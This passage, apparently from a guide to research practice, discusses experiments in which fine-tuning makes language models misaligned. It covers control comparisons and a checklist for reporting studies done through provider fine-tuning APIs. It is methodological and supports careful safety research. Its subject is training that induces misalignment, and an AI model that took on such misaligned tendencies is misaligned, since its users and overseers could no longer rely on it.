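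The design doesn't support ranking the models, because their training recipes differ. Even if all three models show an effect, it may not have the same cause in each. The researcher could look for a cause inside Qwen and Seed-OSS, then use prompts to test whether GPT-4.1 behaves as that explanation predicts.

Researchers also need to compare the models fine-tuned on the control files with the original models. If fine-tuning on popular tastes raises misalignment from 1% to 10%, and fine-tuning on unpopular ones raises it from 1% to 19%, half of the second increase comes from fine-tuning in general.

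### What to report when using a provider's API

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist that asks whether a paper makes general claims about a model, whether others can obtain the same model, and whether the authors had enough information to support their claims. A paper that relies on a provider's fine-tuning API should report:

- the reason for using a closed model, and which claims depend on it
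- the provider, the dated model name, the dates of training and testing, and any announced shutdown date
- the full training and control files, or a description and hash if they can't be public
- every setting the authors chose, the values the service reports for automatic settings, and the settings it doesn't disclose
- every job the authors started, including those that failed or that the provider blocked, with the reasons given
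- the results for each seed and for the control
- all test prompts and answers, the temperature, and the exact version of any model used as a judge
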